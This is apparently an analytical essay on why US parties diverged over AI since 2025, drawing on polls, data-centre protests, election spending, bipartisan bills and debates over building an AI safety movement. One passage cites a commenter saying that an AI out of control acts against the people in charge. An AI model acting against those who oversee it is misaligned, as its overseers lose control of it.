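Messengers can also reduce support. When Zika was presented as an immigration story, hierarchical individualists grew more worried, but egalitarian communitarians grew 0.30 standard deviations less worried. A campaign led by Bannon might similarly make Democrats less worried about AI. Having speakers from both parties appear together should reduce that risk but may not eliminate it. In Ma and Miles's experiment on trade, people were less supportive of an agreement when the other party backed it, so a Republican who sees Bannon and Rice on the same list has a reason to be suspicious as well as a reason to approve. No experiment appears to have tested such a pairing on AI.

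A trusted messenger may also speak up too late, as Trump did when he urged his supporters to get vaccinated. Bannon has a better chance because most Republicans already believe what he would be telling them.

### Choosing a theme

Campaigners could also talk less about extinction and more about harms that people find more urgent. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the group GuardRail Now, worries mainly about extinction but told Transformer that campaigners have to "take side roads" to get to that subject.

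In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored highest at 100 and human extinction lowest at 14. The index compares themes with each other, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. Some of the willingness was real, since more than a quarter of all participants signed a petition for AI regulation.

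The trial did not measure party gaps, so we can't tell whether a theme that scored well moved the left, the right or both. The next table compares the British scores with the American party gaps in polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (environment and jobs) and by Eichen and colleagues (future of humanity).

| Theme | Willingness to act in Britain | American party gap in expecting the harm |
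|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 | 21 points |
| Job losses | 58 | 16 points |
| Harm to relationships | 38 | No comparable question |
| Human extinction | 14 | 7 points |

The themes that did most to make British people act are the ones on which American parties differ most. This comparison rests on only three pairs of numbers, from different countries and different questions, and a party gap in what people expect doesn't measure the effect of a message. But it is a reason not to use the British ranking to plan an American campaign. A march about data centres' water use might be larger than one about extinction and also more Democratic.

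Other themes may carry less risk. The gap in Annenberg's survey was only 9 points on children's safety online, and the message that worked with all four of Engagious's focus groups raised jobs and harm to children before catastrophe. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, so a campaign may not have to choose between the two.

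Leicht's fear is about legislation, though, so no experiment that measures concern can settle it. Another commenter on Transformer's article objected that losing control of AI is a different problem from losing jobs to it, because an AI that is out of control acts against the people in charge, while one that takes jobs may be doing what they want. Congress could pass a law protecting children from chatbots with votes from both parties without regulating the development of superintelligence, and parents who had marched for that law might then stop protesting.

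## What has moved the two parties on AI since 2025

Protests about AI risk were too small to have opened most of the party gap on AI, and the dates of Pew Research Center's polls show that they also came too late. Donald Trump's return to the White House and his alliance with AI companies came early enough, and far more people heard about them than about the protests. The effect of data centres is harder to judge, because opposition to them became prominent in 2026 and is stronger among Democrats.

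### Events and polls in order

The table lists the main events alongside three measures of the party gap: Pew's question on concern about AI, OpenAI's reputation in a yearly poll by Axios and the Harris Poll, and a Georgia poll reported by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

| Date | Event | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | Republicans more concerned by 13 points (Pew) |
| 2024 | | Republicans more concerned by 9 points (Pew); OpenAI's reputation 1 point better among Republicans (Axios) |
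| January 2025 | Trump returns to office | |
| May 2025 | The House passes a budget bill that includes a ten-year ban on state AI regulation | |
| June 2025 | | Democrats more concerned by 1 point (Pew) |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the ban | |
| August 2025 | Technology investors launch Leading the Future, a network of election committees | |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | |
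| February–March 2026 | Marches about AI risk in London and San Francisco | |
| May 2026 | | OpenAI's reputation 12 points better among Republicans (Axios) |
| June 2026 | | Democrats more concerned by 7 points (Pew) |
| August 2026 | Trump attacks communities that refuse data centres | |
| September 2026 | Trump attacks people who warn about AI, then signs a voluntary accord with AI companies | |
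| October 2026 | Democratic groups advertise against Republicans' record on AI | 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans in Georgia oppose more data centres (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution) |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | |
| 11 November 2026 | Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, calls for a national moratorium on data centres | |

Half of the 20-point change since 2023 in the party gap in Pew's polls came between the 2024 and 2025 polls, when Trump won the election and took office. Republican concern fell by 5 points and Democratic concern rose by 5. Over the following year, Republican concern fell by only 1 point, while Democratic concern rose by another 5. An explanation that covers only Republicans, such as loyalty to Trump, doesn't account for most of the change after June 2025.

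Concern among conservative Republicans had fallen 14 points by June 2026, before Trump's attacks that August and September and before most of the Democratic advertising. Only a few small marches had taken place by then, and they could have contributed only a little to the last 6 points in Pew's series. If a tenth of Democrats had heard about the marches, half of them would have had to become more concerned than excited to produce the whole 5-point rise.

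The order of events cannot prove that Trump caused the change. In the months around his return, AI systems also became more capable, Elon Musk took a role in the government, and Republicans probably felt better about the country because their party was running it. Republican concern had begun to fall before Trump won, though that 4-point drop may be partly chance.

### The president and his party

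Trump treated AI as central to economic growth and courted technology executives, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Republicans in Congress only partly supported his approach. The ban on state AI regulation was one item in a large budget bill, so members who voted for the bill did not necessarily support the ban. When the Senate voted on the ban separately, even its chief sponsor, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, voted to remove it, according to Curi's *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (2026).

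Trump then acted without Congress. In a December order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). Some of those states were Republican. Miller and Morris report in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون* that the party's allies in the White House had spent the previous year obstructing Republican-led states that wanted AI safety laws.

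Newsweek used votes and public statements to rate every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour). The average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These ratings are journalists' judgements, and an average can hide disagreement within a party. But if the ratings are roughly right, the positions of members of Congress do little to explain the party gap of over 20 points on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. The president's position explains that gap better, since most voters know far more about him than about their representative's voting record.

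His influence also has limits. In late September Trump and six AI companies signed the accord, and he said the companies would "self-police" under it. One to two weeks later, the University of Georgia polled 1,000 likely Georgia voters for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats said the government should do more to regulate AI, rather than the companies regulating themselves. Most of the state's Republicans therefore preferred the policy that Trump had just declined to adopt. Some may not have heard of the accord, and no earlier poll shows whether it changed anyone's mind.

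### OpenAI and Anthropic

Public opinion of the AI companies is a rough natural experiment, because the companies make similar products but have had different relations with Trump. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. For Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, the gap was only 1 point in 2026.

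Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration earlier that year over its refusal to remove safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. It did not have a gap like OpenAI's, which suggests that people were judging the companies partly by whose side they seemed to be on. If the parties had divided over AI as a technology, both companies should have had similar gaps. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that every AI firm in its list except Anthropic had "shifted to the right".

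The comparison is limited because Axios gives no 2024 figure for Anthropic, so we cannot tell whether its partisan gap has changed. The gap may also be only 1 point because Republicans came to trust AI companies more in general but Anthropic less after the quarrel. Anthropic ranked 15th of 100 companies for reputation while OpenAI ranked 68th, so Democrats may have liked Anthropic better for reasons unrelated to Trump.

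Axios suggests that age is another cause, because young people lean Democratic and fear for entry-level jobs. In the Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. But the generations differed little on a similar question. In Generation Z, the youngest group, 42% expected AI to harm people like them, compared with 33% to 39% in the older groups. If Generation Z made up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, that age difference would account for only about half a point of the 8-point party gap.

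### Money and advertising

Technology companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, but little of the spending on AI policy could have taught voters to link a position on AI with a party. HR NEWS (2026) reports that Leading the Future, which wants a single national set of AI rules, says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its largest named donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, supports transparency requirements and opposes overriding state laws. Anthropic gave a reported $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

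Each network has separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans. *Three midterm tests of AI's political influence* (Curi, 2026) reports that the networks together spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their advertisements largely avoided AI. Voters would not have learned where either party stood on AI from an advertisement on another subject.

The networks' most expensive fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First's spent about $13.2 million for him. He lost by about four points in June. Afterwards both networks cut back, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised by HR NEWS.

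Other technology money went mostly to Republicans. According to Miller and Morris, technology donors gave more than $600 million to Republican campaign committees and groups. Musk was by far the largest donor of the election. These donations let Democrats attack the industry and Trump together. James Talarico, their Senate candidate in Texas, said Musk was trying to buy "his own personal US senator", as Common Dreams' *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports.

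Newsweek found that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres. At the end of October, a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together added $4 million in four House districts, attacking Republicans for voting for the budget bill with the ban on state AI laws. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, ran advertisements against Democrats as well as Republicans, and candidates from each party accused the other party of serving the AI industry.

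Democratic politicians had been talking more about technology all year. *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Upswing, a research firm working for a group that wants technology regulation, studied 21 possible presidential candidates. Between January and mid-October, the candidates' mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in their press releases. These counts cover technology in general, including bans on phones in schools.

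These messages could have moved some Democrats by June 2026, but they came too late to explain the larger shift a year earlier. Their effect may show up in later polls. In September, the Times/Siena poll found the parties almost level on AI. Tomorrow Together's polling later gave Democrats a lead of 7 to 10 points in the four districts on holding AI executives to account. A poll for the campaign group Climate Power put them 21 points ahead on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But both later polls come from groups with an interest in the result, and they asked about narrower subjects than the Times/Siena poll did.

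### Data centres as a test of prominent protest

Opposition to data centres grew quickly. In August 2026, Elliott wrote in *The GOP'S Data Center Panic* (2026) that state leaders of both parties had been competing for the buildings less than a year earlier. By August residents were protesting, and hundreds of municipalities have since banned data centres, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) in American Journal News, a Democratic-leaning outlet. In September, opponents took a bus tour through important midterm states, Talcott reported in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (2026).

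The Georgia poll found a 32-point gap between the parties on building more data centres, compared with a 21-point gap on regulation. This seems to support the idea that prominence and visible campaigners divide the parties, but a single poll can't show whether the gap grew, and no earlier Georgia poll appears to have asked the same question. Democrats may have been much more hostile to data centres from the start, since they worry more about the environment. The interviews also took place during a campaign for governor in which the Democrat, who won, took a hard line on data centres.

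Other evidence shows more agreement. CBS News found in its exit poll that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community, even as they voted for Republican candidates. The questions differ, because a person can accept data centres in general and not want one nearby. ABC News recently asked both questions in one poll, and 66% of Americans opposed building more in the country while 72% opposed one in their community. If Republicans are 45% of the public and account for all of that 6-point difference, their opposition would be about 13 points higher on the local question. That would raise the 47% in Georgia to 60%, so both findings can be right.

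On 3 November, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local votes on data centre measures. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said there was not much difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions.

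Persily's observation is about places, and ballots are secret, so it cannot show how each party's supporters voted. The places are also unusual, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where a company wants to build. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio and ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

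Republican politicians in several states moved towards the protesters, which is the opposite of one party capturing the issue. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in August he froze new connections to the electricity grid for data centres. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate there, also changed his position. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, backed a moratorium. In September, a member of the Republican National Committee broke with Trump over the subject.

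Republican voters had local reasons to oppose data centres. About 75% of those under construction are in mostly Republican states, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026). A Republican who fears a higher electricity bill can oppose a nearby data centre without thinking about which party agrees. AI risk offers no such local interest, so protest about it could divide voters more than protest about data centres has. Data centres also divided Republican candidates. *The unique Republican divide on data centers* (Merica and Choi, 2026) described a party caught between its voters and its president four months before the midterm elections.

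Even so, Trump's open support for data centres did not make most Republicans want one. In August he wrote that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 76% of all voters in NBC News's exit poll three months later said they would oppose one in their community. A party leader's position seems to influence people less when they expect to bear the burden themselves.

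### Bills with sponsors from both parties

The parties have also worked together on AI in Congress, mostly on liability, testing and electricity prices.

| Proposal | Republican sponsor | Democratic sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Josh Hawley | Dick Durbin | Let people harmed by an AI system claim under product liability law |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte | Lori Trahan | Require the largest developers to have independent audits and report incidents |
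| GRID Act | Josh Hawley | Richard Blumenthal | Make data centres supply their own power, so that households do not pay for it |

The FRONTIER Act bears most directly on AI risk. Its sponsors present it as one national standard to replace differing state requirements, but many Democrats refuse to override state law. Blair Levin, a former Democratic official at the communications regulator, told Broadband Breakfast before the election that a Democratic House would not pass a bill that broadly overrode state rules, and that Trump was unlikely to sign one that left them in place. Disagreement over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI could therefore block a bill whose content both parties accept.

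Hawley went furthest of the Republicans. Eight days after the election, he became the first Republican senator to call for a national moratorium on data centres, according to *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026). In March, Bernie Sanders and the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to pause new data centres because they wanted time to regulate AI. Hawley's spokesperson said he wanted a halt until Congress guaranteed that electricity rates would not rise, according to a report reprinted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. Hawley listed the moratorium next to ending funding for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions. Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) criticised him for abandoning conservative principles.

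### How each party read the election

By 19 November Democrats had gained 44 House seats and nine Senate seats, and many of them saw this as a mandate to act against the AI industry. Miller and Morris report that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, said her party should push from day one for a halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Abdul El-Sayed, who ran against Rogers in Michigan, had also campaigned for such a ban. These proposals are close to the demands of the AI-risk marchers, and if the party adopted them, that would be a step towards partisan capture.

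Republican leaders mostly talked about issues other than AI. Vice President J.D. Vance blamed the war with Iran, the cost of living and ties with Israel, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis called for a ban on stock trading by lawmakers. Trump blamed the candidates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s grip on his party is in question as Republicans reel* (2026).

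Some Republican activists did blame AI for the result. Amy Kremer, who helped organise Trump's rally of 6 January 2021, said the party had gambled on AI money and ignored its voters. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, wanted the party to send the technology executives back to Silicon Valley. He also runs the Alliance for Secure AI, so he had an interest in blaming AI.

Polls give a mixed picture of how much AI and data centres mattered to voters. In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% a major factor. But in an October NBC poll, only 3% named them as the country's most important issue, Reason reported. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found after the election that AI came last among the things that had driven people's votes, at 1%. When he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, though, people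 put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favour of AI. This is hard to interpret without knowing the share of winning Republicans with similar records, which may have been nearly as high. Reason noted that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The message may have failed, Republicans may have made it less effective by taking the same position, or Democrats may have used it more in difficult districts.

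Politicians' beliefs about the election result could matter more than its actual cause. Before the election, Levin predicted that if Abbott lost and the Democrat Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat, others would conclude that the revolt against AI was real. Both happened. Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser to a Republican regulator, expected a Democratic wave to push Republicans towards tougher AI bills. Levin thought DeSantis or Hawley might run for president against Vance on an anti-AI platform. If Republicans do move in that direction, the gap between the parties could narrow while AI becomes a more prominent issue.

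### Comparing the causes

The table compares protest with the other possible causes of the party gap.

| Possible cause | What it could explain | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's support for AI | The fall in Republican concern by June 2025, and Republicans' better opinion of OpenAI | The fall in Republican concern before he won, and Republican opposition to local data centres |
| Democrats' dislike of Trump and his allies in the industry | Rising Democratic concern since 2025, and the narrow gap on Anthropic | Why Democrats object to some data centres that have little to do with him |
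| Democratic campaigning | Some of the change in 2026 | The change up to June 2025 |
| The AI industry's election spending | The impression that technology companies are on the Republican side | Much of the gap on policy, since the AI committees' advertisements rarely mentioned AI |
| Fear for jobs and electricity bills | Rising concern among Democrats | Why Republicans with similar jobs and bills did not become more concerned |
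| Protest against data centres | Perhaps some of the gap in Georgia | Why Republican candidates joined the opposition |
| Protest about AI risk | At most a little of the change in 2026 | The change up to June 2025 |

Trump's position and Democrats' reaction to it best match the timing of the parties' shifts on AI, and the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic provides a different kind of evidence for the same explanation. The causes also reinforced each other. Democrats had more to gain from attacking data centres because Trump defended them, and rising electricity bills gave Democrats a specific problem to cite. Protest may also have made AI a more useful issue for candidates in both parties, and the timing of poll results cannot rule this out.

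A pollster with monthly data could test the effect of leaders separately by comparing Republicans in Texas, before and after Abbott's reversal in August 2026, with Republicans in a state whose governor kept supporting data centres. Abbott probably moved his voters if opposition rose only in Texas, and was probably following them if it rose equally in both states. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

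The technology companies may provide another test of what caused the 12-point gap. OpenAI, Meta and Palantir hired lobbyists with closer ties to the Democrats as the election approached, and the right-wing activist Laura Loomer predicted that technology giants would go back to supporting the left. If they do, and Republicans' opinion of OpenAI then falls while Democrats' recovers, the companies' political alliances would look like the main cause. If the gap stays the same after such a switch, Republicans and Democrats may have come to disagree about the technology itself.

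## What party division would cost, compared with staying out of sight

Premise 5, that capture by one party would harm the cause, looks strong after the midterm elections. Democrats held 47 Senate seats before the vote, counting two independents, and their nine gains make 56. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote. Approving a treaty or overriding a veto takes 67 if every senator votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, a law to slow AI down would need four Republican senators, or 11 if Trump vetoed it. A treaty would need 11 even if Trump had negotiated it.

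Whether that makes party division harmful depends on what campaigners could achieve without it, because a cause that both parties ignore does not get 67 votes either.

### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, made a seven-step argument against building a popular movement.

1. Arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to fill a movement, so organisers will recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies.
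2. Useful safety policy changes as the technology changes, but a movement finds it hard to change its demands. One built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would already be out of date.
3. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could count deaths. AI campaigners have no such number to keep them on course.
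4. The movement will therefore drift towards whatever its members care about most.
5. Politicians can then win its votes with popular bills that do little for safety.
6. Once people learn that donors set the movement up, politicians will also stop trusting the public concern that existed before it.
7. Opponents will use the movement's worst moments against researchers and policy experts, especially if the same donors pay for both.

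Leicht mainly fears capture by other causes rather than by a party, so a reader could reject premise 5 and still agree with him. He would prefer narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists on copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

Leicht's example for step 6 is the Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI laws. He thinks the opposition succeeded because senators believed it was genuine, and that the ban's supporters could have dismissed it if donors had organised it. This is a guess about what might have happened, since the opposition won. PauseAI did campaign against the ban, and Leicht suggests that its campaign did no damage only because Steve Bannon's was much larger.

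Step 7 has better support. Transformer reported that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. The center evidently thought that one campaigner's words could damage its other work.

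Step 2 is weaker, because movements can change their demands. Leicht argues that the Brexit campaign united people around one demand and could not easily move them on to another, but Nigel Farage has since gathered many of the same voters behind Reform UK, which campaigns mainly on immigration. When movements change their demands, though, they tend to choose what their supporters want over what experts advise.

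### What the movement's supporters reply

Alex McCoy of Humans First calls Leicht's outlook "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that turn up with organised supporters will shape the bill. If people worried about AI risk stay away, the bill will leave out their concerns.

Others say that working quietly has already done harm. Transformer argues that years of private meetings made outsiders distrust AI safety researchers and left lobbyists and populist politicians to fill the gap. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, insularity was among the main complaints. One of them, Daniel Filan, compared the field to a world where people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

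The quiet approach won some policies, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that made companies share information. Britain set up a government institute to test models, and European lawmakers put testing and transparency requirements into the AI Act. But the European Union moved to weaken and delay its law, and Trump rescinded Biden's order after the White House changed parties, even though no mass movement had drawn attention to the order.

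Radical protest can also help moderate groups. The campaign group Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public distinguishes the moderates from the radicals, but he doubts that it would do so with AI safety groups.

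PauseAI's American branch also fears party division. Felix de Simone, its organising director, said that campaigners must avoid what happened to climate change "at all costs", and stresses messages for both parties. He and Leicht disagree mostly about whether a movement can be large without belonging to one side.

### What one party can do alone

For *Non-Party Government* (2019), Frances Lee, a political scientist now at Princeton, and James Curry of the University of Utah listed 254 priorities of majority parties in Congress between 1985 and 2016. Only 10, or 4%, ended in clear success without support from the minority party's members and top leaders, according to Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules?*. Different parties had controlled Congress and the presidency for 75% of the time since 1980.

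The count stops before several large party-line laws, including Republican tax cuts in 2017 and Democratic pandemic relief in 2021. Roll Call's *2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that party-line voting in Congress reached a record in 2025. House Republican leaders kept an average of 95% of their members together on votes that divided the parties, and won more than 90% of those votes. A party that controls both houses and the presidency can now do more alone than it could in the 1990s. But Democrats have had that control for only six of the 46 years since 1981.

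Presidents make it harder for the parties to agree on an issue when they take it up. In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), Lee studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda, even after she controlled for the subject. She argues that a president's success helps his party at the next election, so the other party has a reason to oppose even proposals it might otherwise accept.

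Campaigners for a treaty cannot avoid this problem, since only the president can negotiate one. But Lee's result is an average over many issues, and a treaty from Trump might be an exception. Republican senators would find it easier to support than a Democratic president's treaty, and many Democrats already want a treaty.

### Whether bills pass more easily when few people notice

In *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (Slow Boring, 2021), Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon draw a practical lesson from Lee's work. The minority party does not want to give the president a victory on a bill everybody knows about, but its members can vote for a bill hardly anybody knows about without seeming to help him. The writers list laws that passed this way, including a rewrite of federal schools policy under Barack Obama and tougher rules on money laundering under Trump.

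They advise campaigners to keep the cause from looking partisan, educate congressional staff and help interested members write bills. They advise against building a mass membership group to demand change, unless it can produce an electoral landslide.

Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* objects that bipartisan support may be the cause of low coverage rather than the result. Reporters like conflict, so they may write little about a bill that will pass easily. If so, keeping a controversial bill quiet would not help it. Biden's infrastructure bill is a useful test because the parties were still arguing about it when Yglesias and Bazelon wrote. It remained prominent, and a few weeks later it passed the Senate with votes from both parties.

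Curry and Lee's results also count against the strong form of the theory. They found substantial support from both parties even for most landmark laws, which people usually hear about.

The theory is more persuasive when a bill has to be precise. Leicht restated his case on those grounds in *Seductive Salience* in April 2026. He argues that once an AI issue becomes prominent, policy follows the public mood. For example, if unemployment rises for any reason, people will blame AI and politicians will respond to that. He would therefore keep quiet about treaties and safety rules for the most advanced models, where he thinks a badly designed measure could be worse than none. He would accept publicity for policies that cannot pass without it, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses.

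Leicht also thinks public pressure is better at stopping things than at designing them. The opponents of the ban on state AI laws ranged from musicians in Nashville to people who fear extinction, and they did not have to agree on an alternative. A pause falls somewhere between stopping and designing, because "stop" is a simple demand but a law would have to define which systems must stop and how anyone could check.

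### The American climate law

A cause adopted by one party can fail even when that party holds power. In 2009 Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress but failed to pass a limit on greenhouse gas emissions. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, note that more than one in six House Democrats voted against the bill, so it needed Republican votes to pass the House. It died in 2010 in the Senate, where negotiators had worked as hard to win over doubtful Democrats as Republicans.

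In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy, without a single Republican vote in either house. Egan and Mullin call it the most consequential federal climate law to that point and partly credit polarisation for its passage. Democrats had lost many of their seats in areas that depended on coal and oil, and unions and environmental groups were fighting each other less. Campaigners had also learned from the failure of 2010 to mobilise people who already cared instead of trying to persuade unconvinced politicians. The party was therefore more willing to spend its short time in power on the climate.

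The law lasted three years before Republicans cut much of it in July 2025, in the budget bill that had earlier contained the ban on state AI laws. They ended the tax credits for buying electric cars and shortened those for wind and solar power, though credits for nuclear power and batteries largely survived. Egan and Mullin had hoped jobs in clean energy would make Republicans more protective of it, since four solidly Republican states had 38% of the country's clean-power capacity. Local interests may have softened the cuts, but Republicans from those four states voted for them.

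Some climate laws also passed with less public attention. In December 2020 Trump signed a bill that provided $35 billion for clean-energy research and required a reduction in hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Yglesias and Bazelon cite this bill as an example. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve an international agreement to cut the same gases, which is above the two-thirds majority an AI treaty would need.

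The laws passed quietly were much smaller. Senate Democrats put the energy and climate spending in their 2022 law at $369 billion, more than ten times the amount in the quiet 2020 law. Republicans would have had to cancel over nine tenths of that spending before the 2020 law was the larger of the two. Money is a crude measure, because research grants and subsidies do different things and the limits on hydrofluorocarbons cost the government little. Still, there is no sign that a quiet approach alone would have achieved more.

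Loud campaigning also didn't prevent laws from passing with little public attention. The 2020 bill passed 15 months after the global climate strikes, when voters were already far apart on climate. EESI, an environmental policy institute, tracked 393 environment and energy bills in the first three months of 2026 and found that proposals on wildfires, disasters and permits were still more likely to attract support from both parties.

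American manufacturers wanted the hydrofluorocarbon measures and had replacement chemicals to sell. An AI pause would not have that kind of industry support. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a rule that the leading companies already follow and want their rivals to follow too.

A party-line law would be less useful for AI than it was for the climate, for two reasons. Democrats got around the filibuster in 2022 with a budget procedure that covers taxes and spending, which suits subsidies but not a ban on developing certain systems. Repeal would also undo more, because companies could resume work as soon as a new government lifted a pause, while a wind farm built with a subsidy keeps running after the subsidy ends. The pause would then have helped only to the extent that researchers had made use of the time.

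### Agreement can also mean inaction

Climate policy also stalled for reasons other than party division. In July 1997, when Republican and Democratic voters still held similar views on global warming, the Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the economy. The Kyoto Protocol did exempt them, and no president sent it to the Senate. An AI treaty that seemed to bind the United States more tightly than China could also face opposition from both parties.

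In Britain, agreement between the parties produced a climate law. Friends of the Earth began a public campaign for one in 2005, and only a handful of members of Parliament voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. The Conservative leader promised in 2025 to repeal it. The case is encouraging for AI campaigners, but Britain's government can pass a law without the opposition's votes, so it had less need of agreement.

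### Who wins when nobody is watching

Keeping an issue quiet helps people who already have influence. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers oppose the sale. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but he found that the public rarely paid attention to the rules and that political parties mostly stayed out of the matter. His main finding, given in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that business has less power over an issue when the public cares more about it.

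He explained again in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) that companies benefit from their expertise and contacts in private negotiations. Governments respond to voters only when they think voters are watching, so a side with less money can win by attracting news coverage. Mark A. Smith found a similar pattern in the United States, according to *American Affairs*. Across more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, took a position, the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it.

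Business can still win when an issue gets public attention. Swiss companies helped defeat an inheritance tax in a public vote by presenting it as a threat to small firms. Quiet politics can also benefit insiders other than business, and Culpepper cites Danish unions that do well in private deals.

Leicht thinks AI safety groups are insiders of this kind. He rejects the comparison with poor charities fighting tobacco companies, because the groups that want regulation have money, good policy ideas and connections in Washington. Spending in the Manhattan primary gives him some support, since the network that favours regulation outspent the industry's network. But companies also have lobbyists, engineers who understand the systems, and the power to decide what they disclose.

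He concedes that companies may refuse to compromise, and that advocates of regulation would then have good reason to appeal to the public. He wants the threat of a populist campaign to make companies negotiate. His quiet strategy therefore depends on the people he would discourage, because the threat works only if somebody can organise public anger.

Staying out of sight also raises a democratic objection, which Leicht says troubles him. He proposes that technology policy specialists on both sides use their political spending to keep politicians from raising certain AI issues for a while. Elected officials could then work out a solution, and voters could judge the results later. But voters cannot easily judge a record that both sides have paid to keep out of election campaigns. If the solution fails irreversibly, voters may also have nothing useful left to decide.

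### Four possible outcomes for AI policy

Salience and party division can combine in four ways. The examples in the table come from AI where possible and from climate policy otherwise.

| Outcome | Who can act | What they can probably do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure and shared | Committees, agencies, companies and expert groups | Pass technical rules that large companies will accept | The 2020 limits on hydrofluorocarbons |
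| Prominent and shared | Congress and the president, under pressure from voters of both parties | Pass costly laws, approve a treaty or block an unpopular bill | The 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI laws |
| Prominent and divided | The party in power, and states that one party controls | Pass strong laws that the other party may later repeal | The Inflation Reduction Act |
| Obscure and divided | The president, agencies and lobbyists | Issue orders that the next president can withdraw | Biden's executive order on AI |

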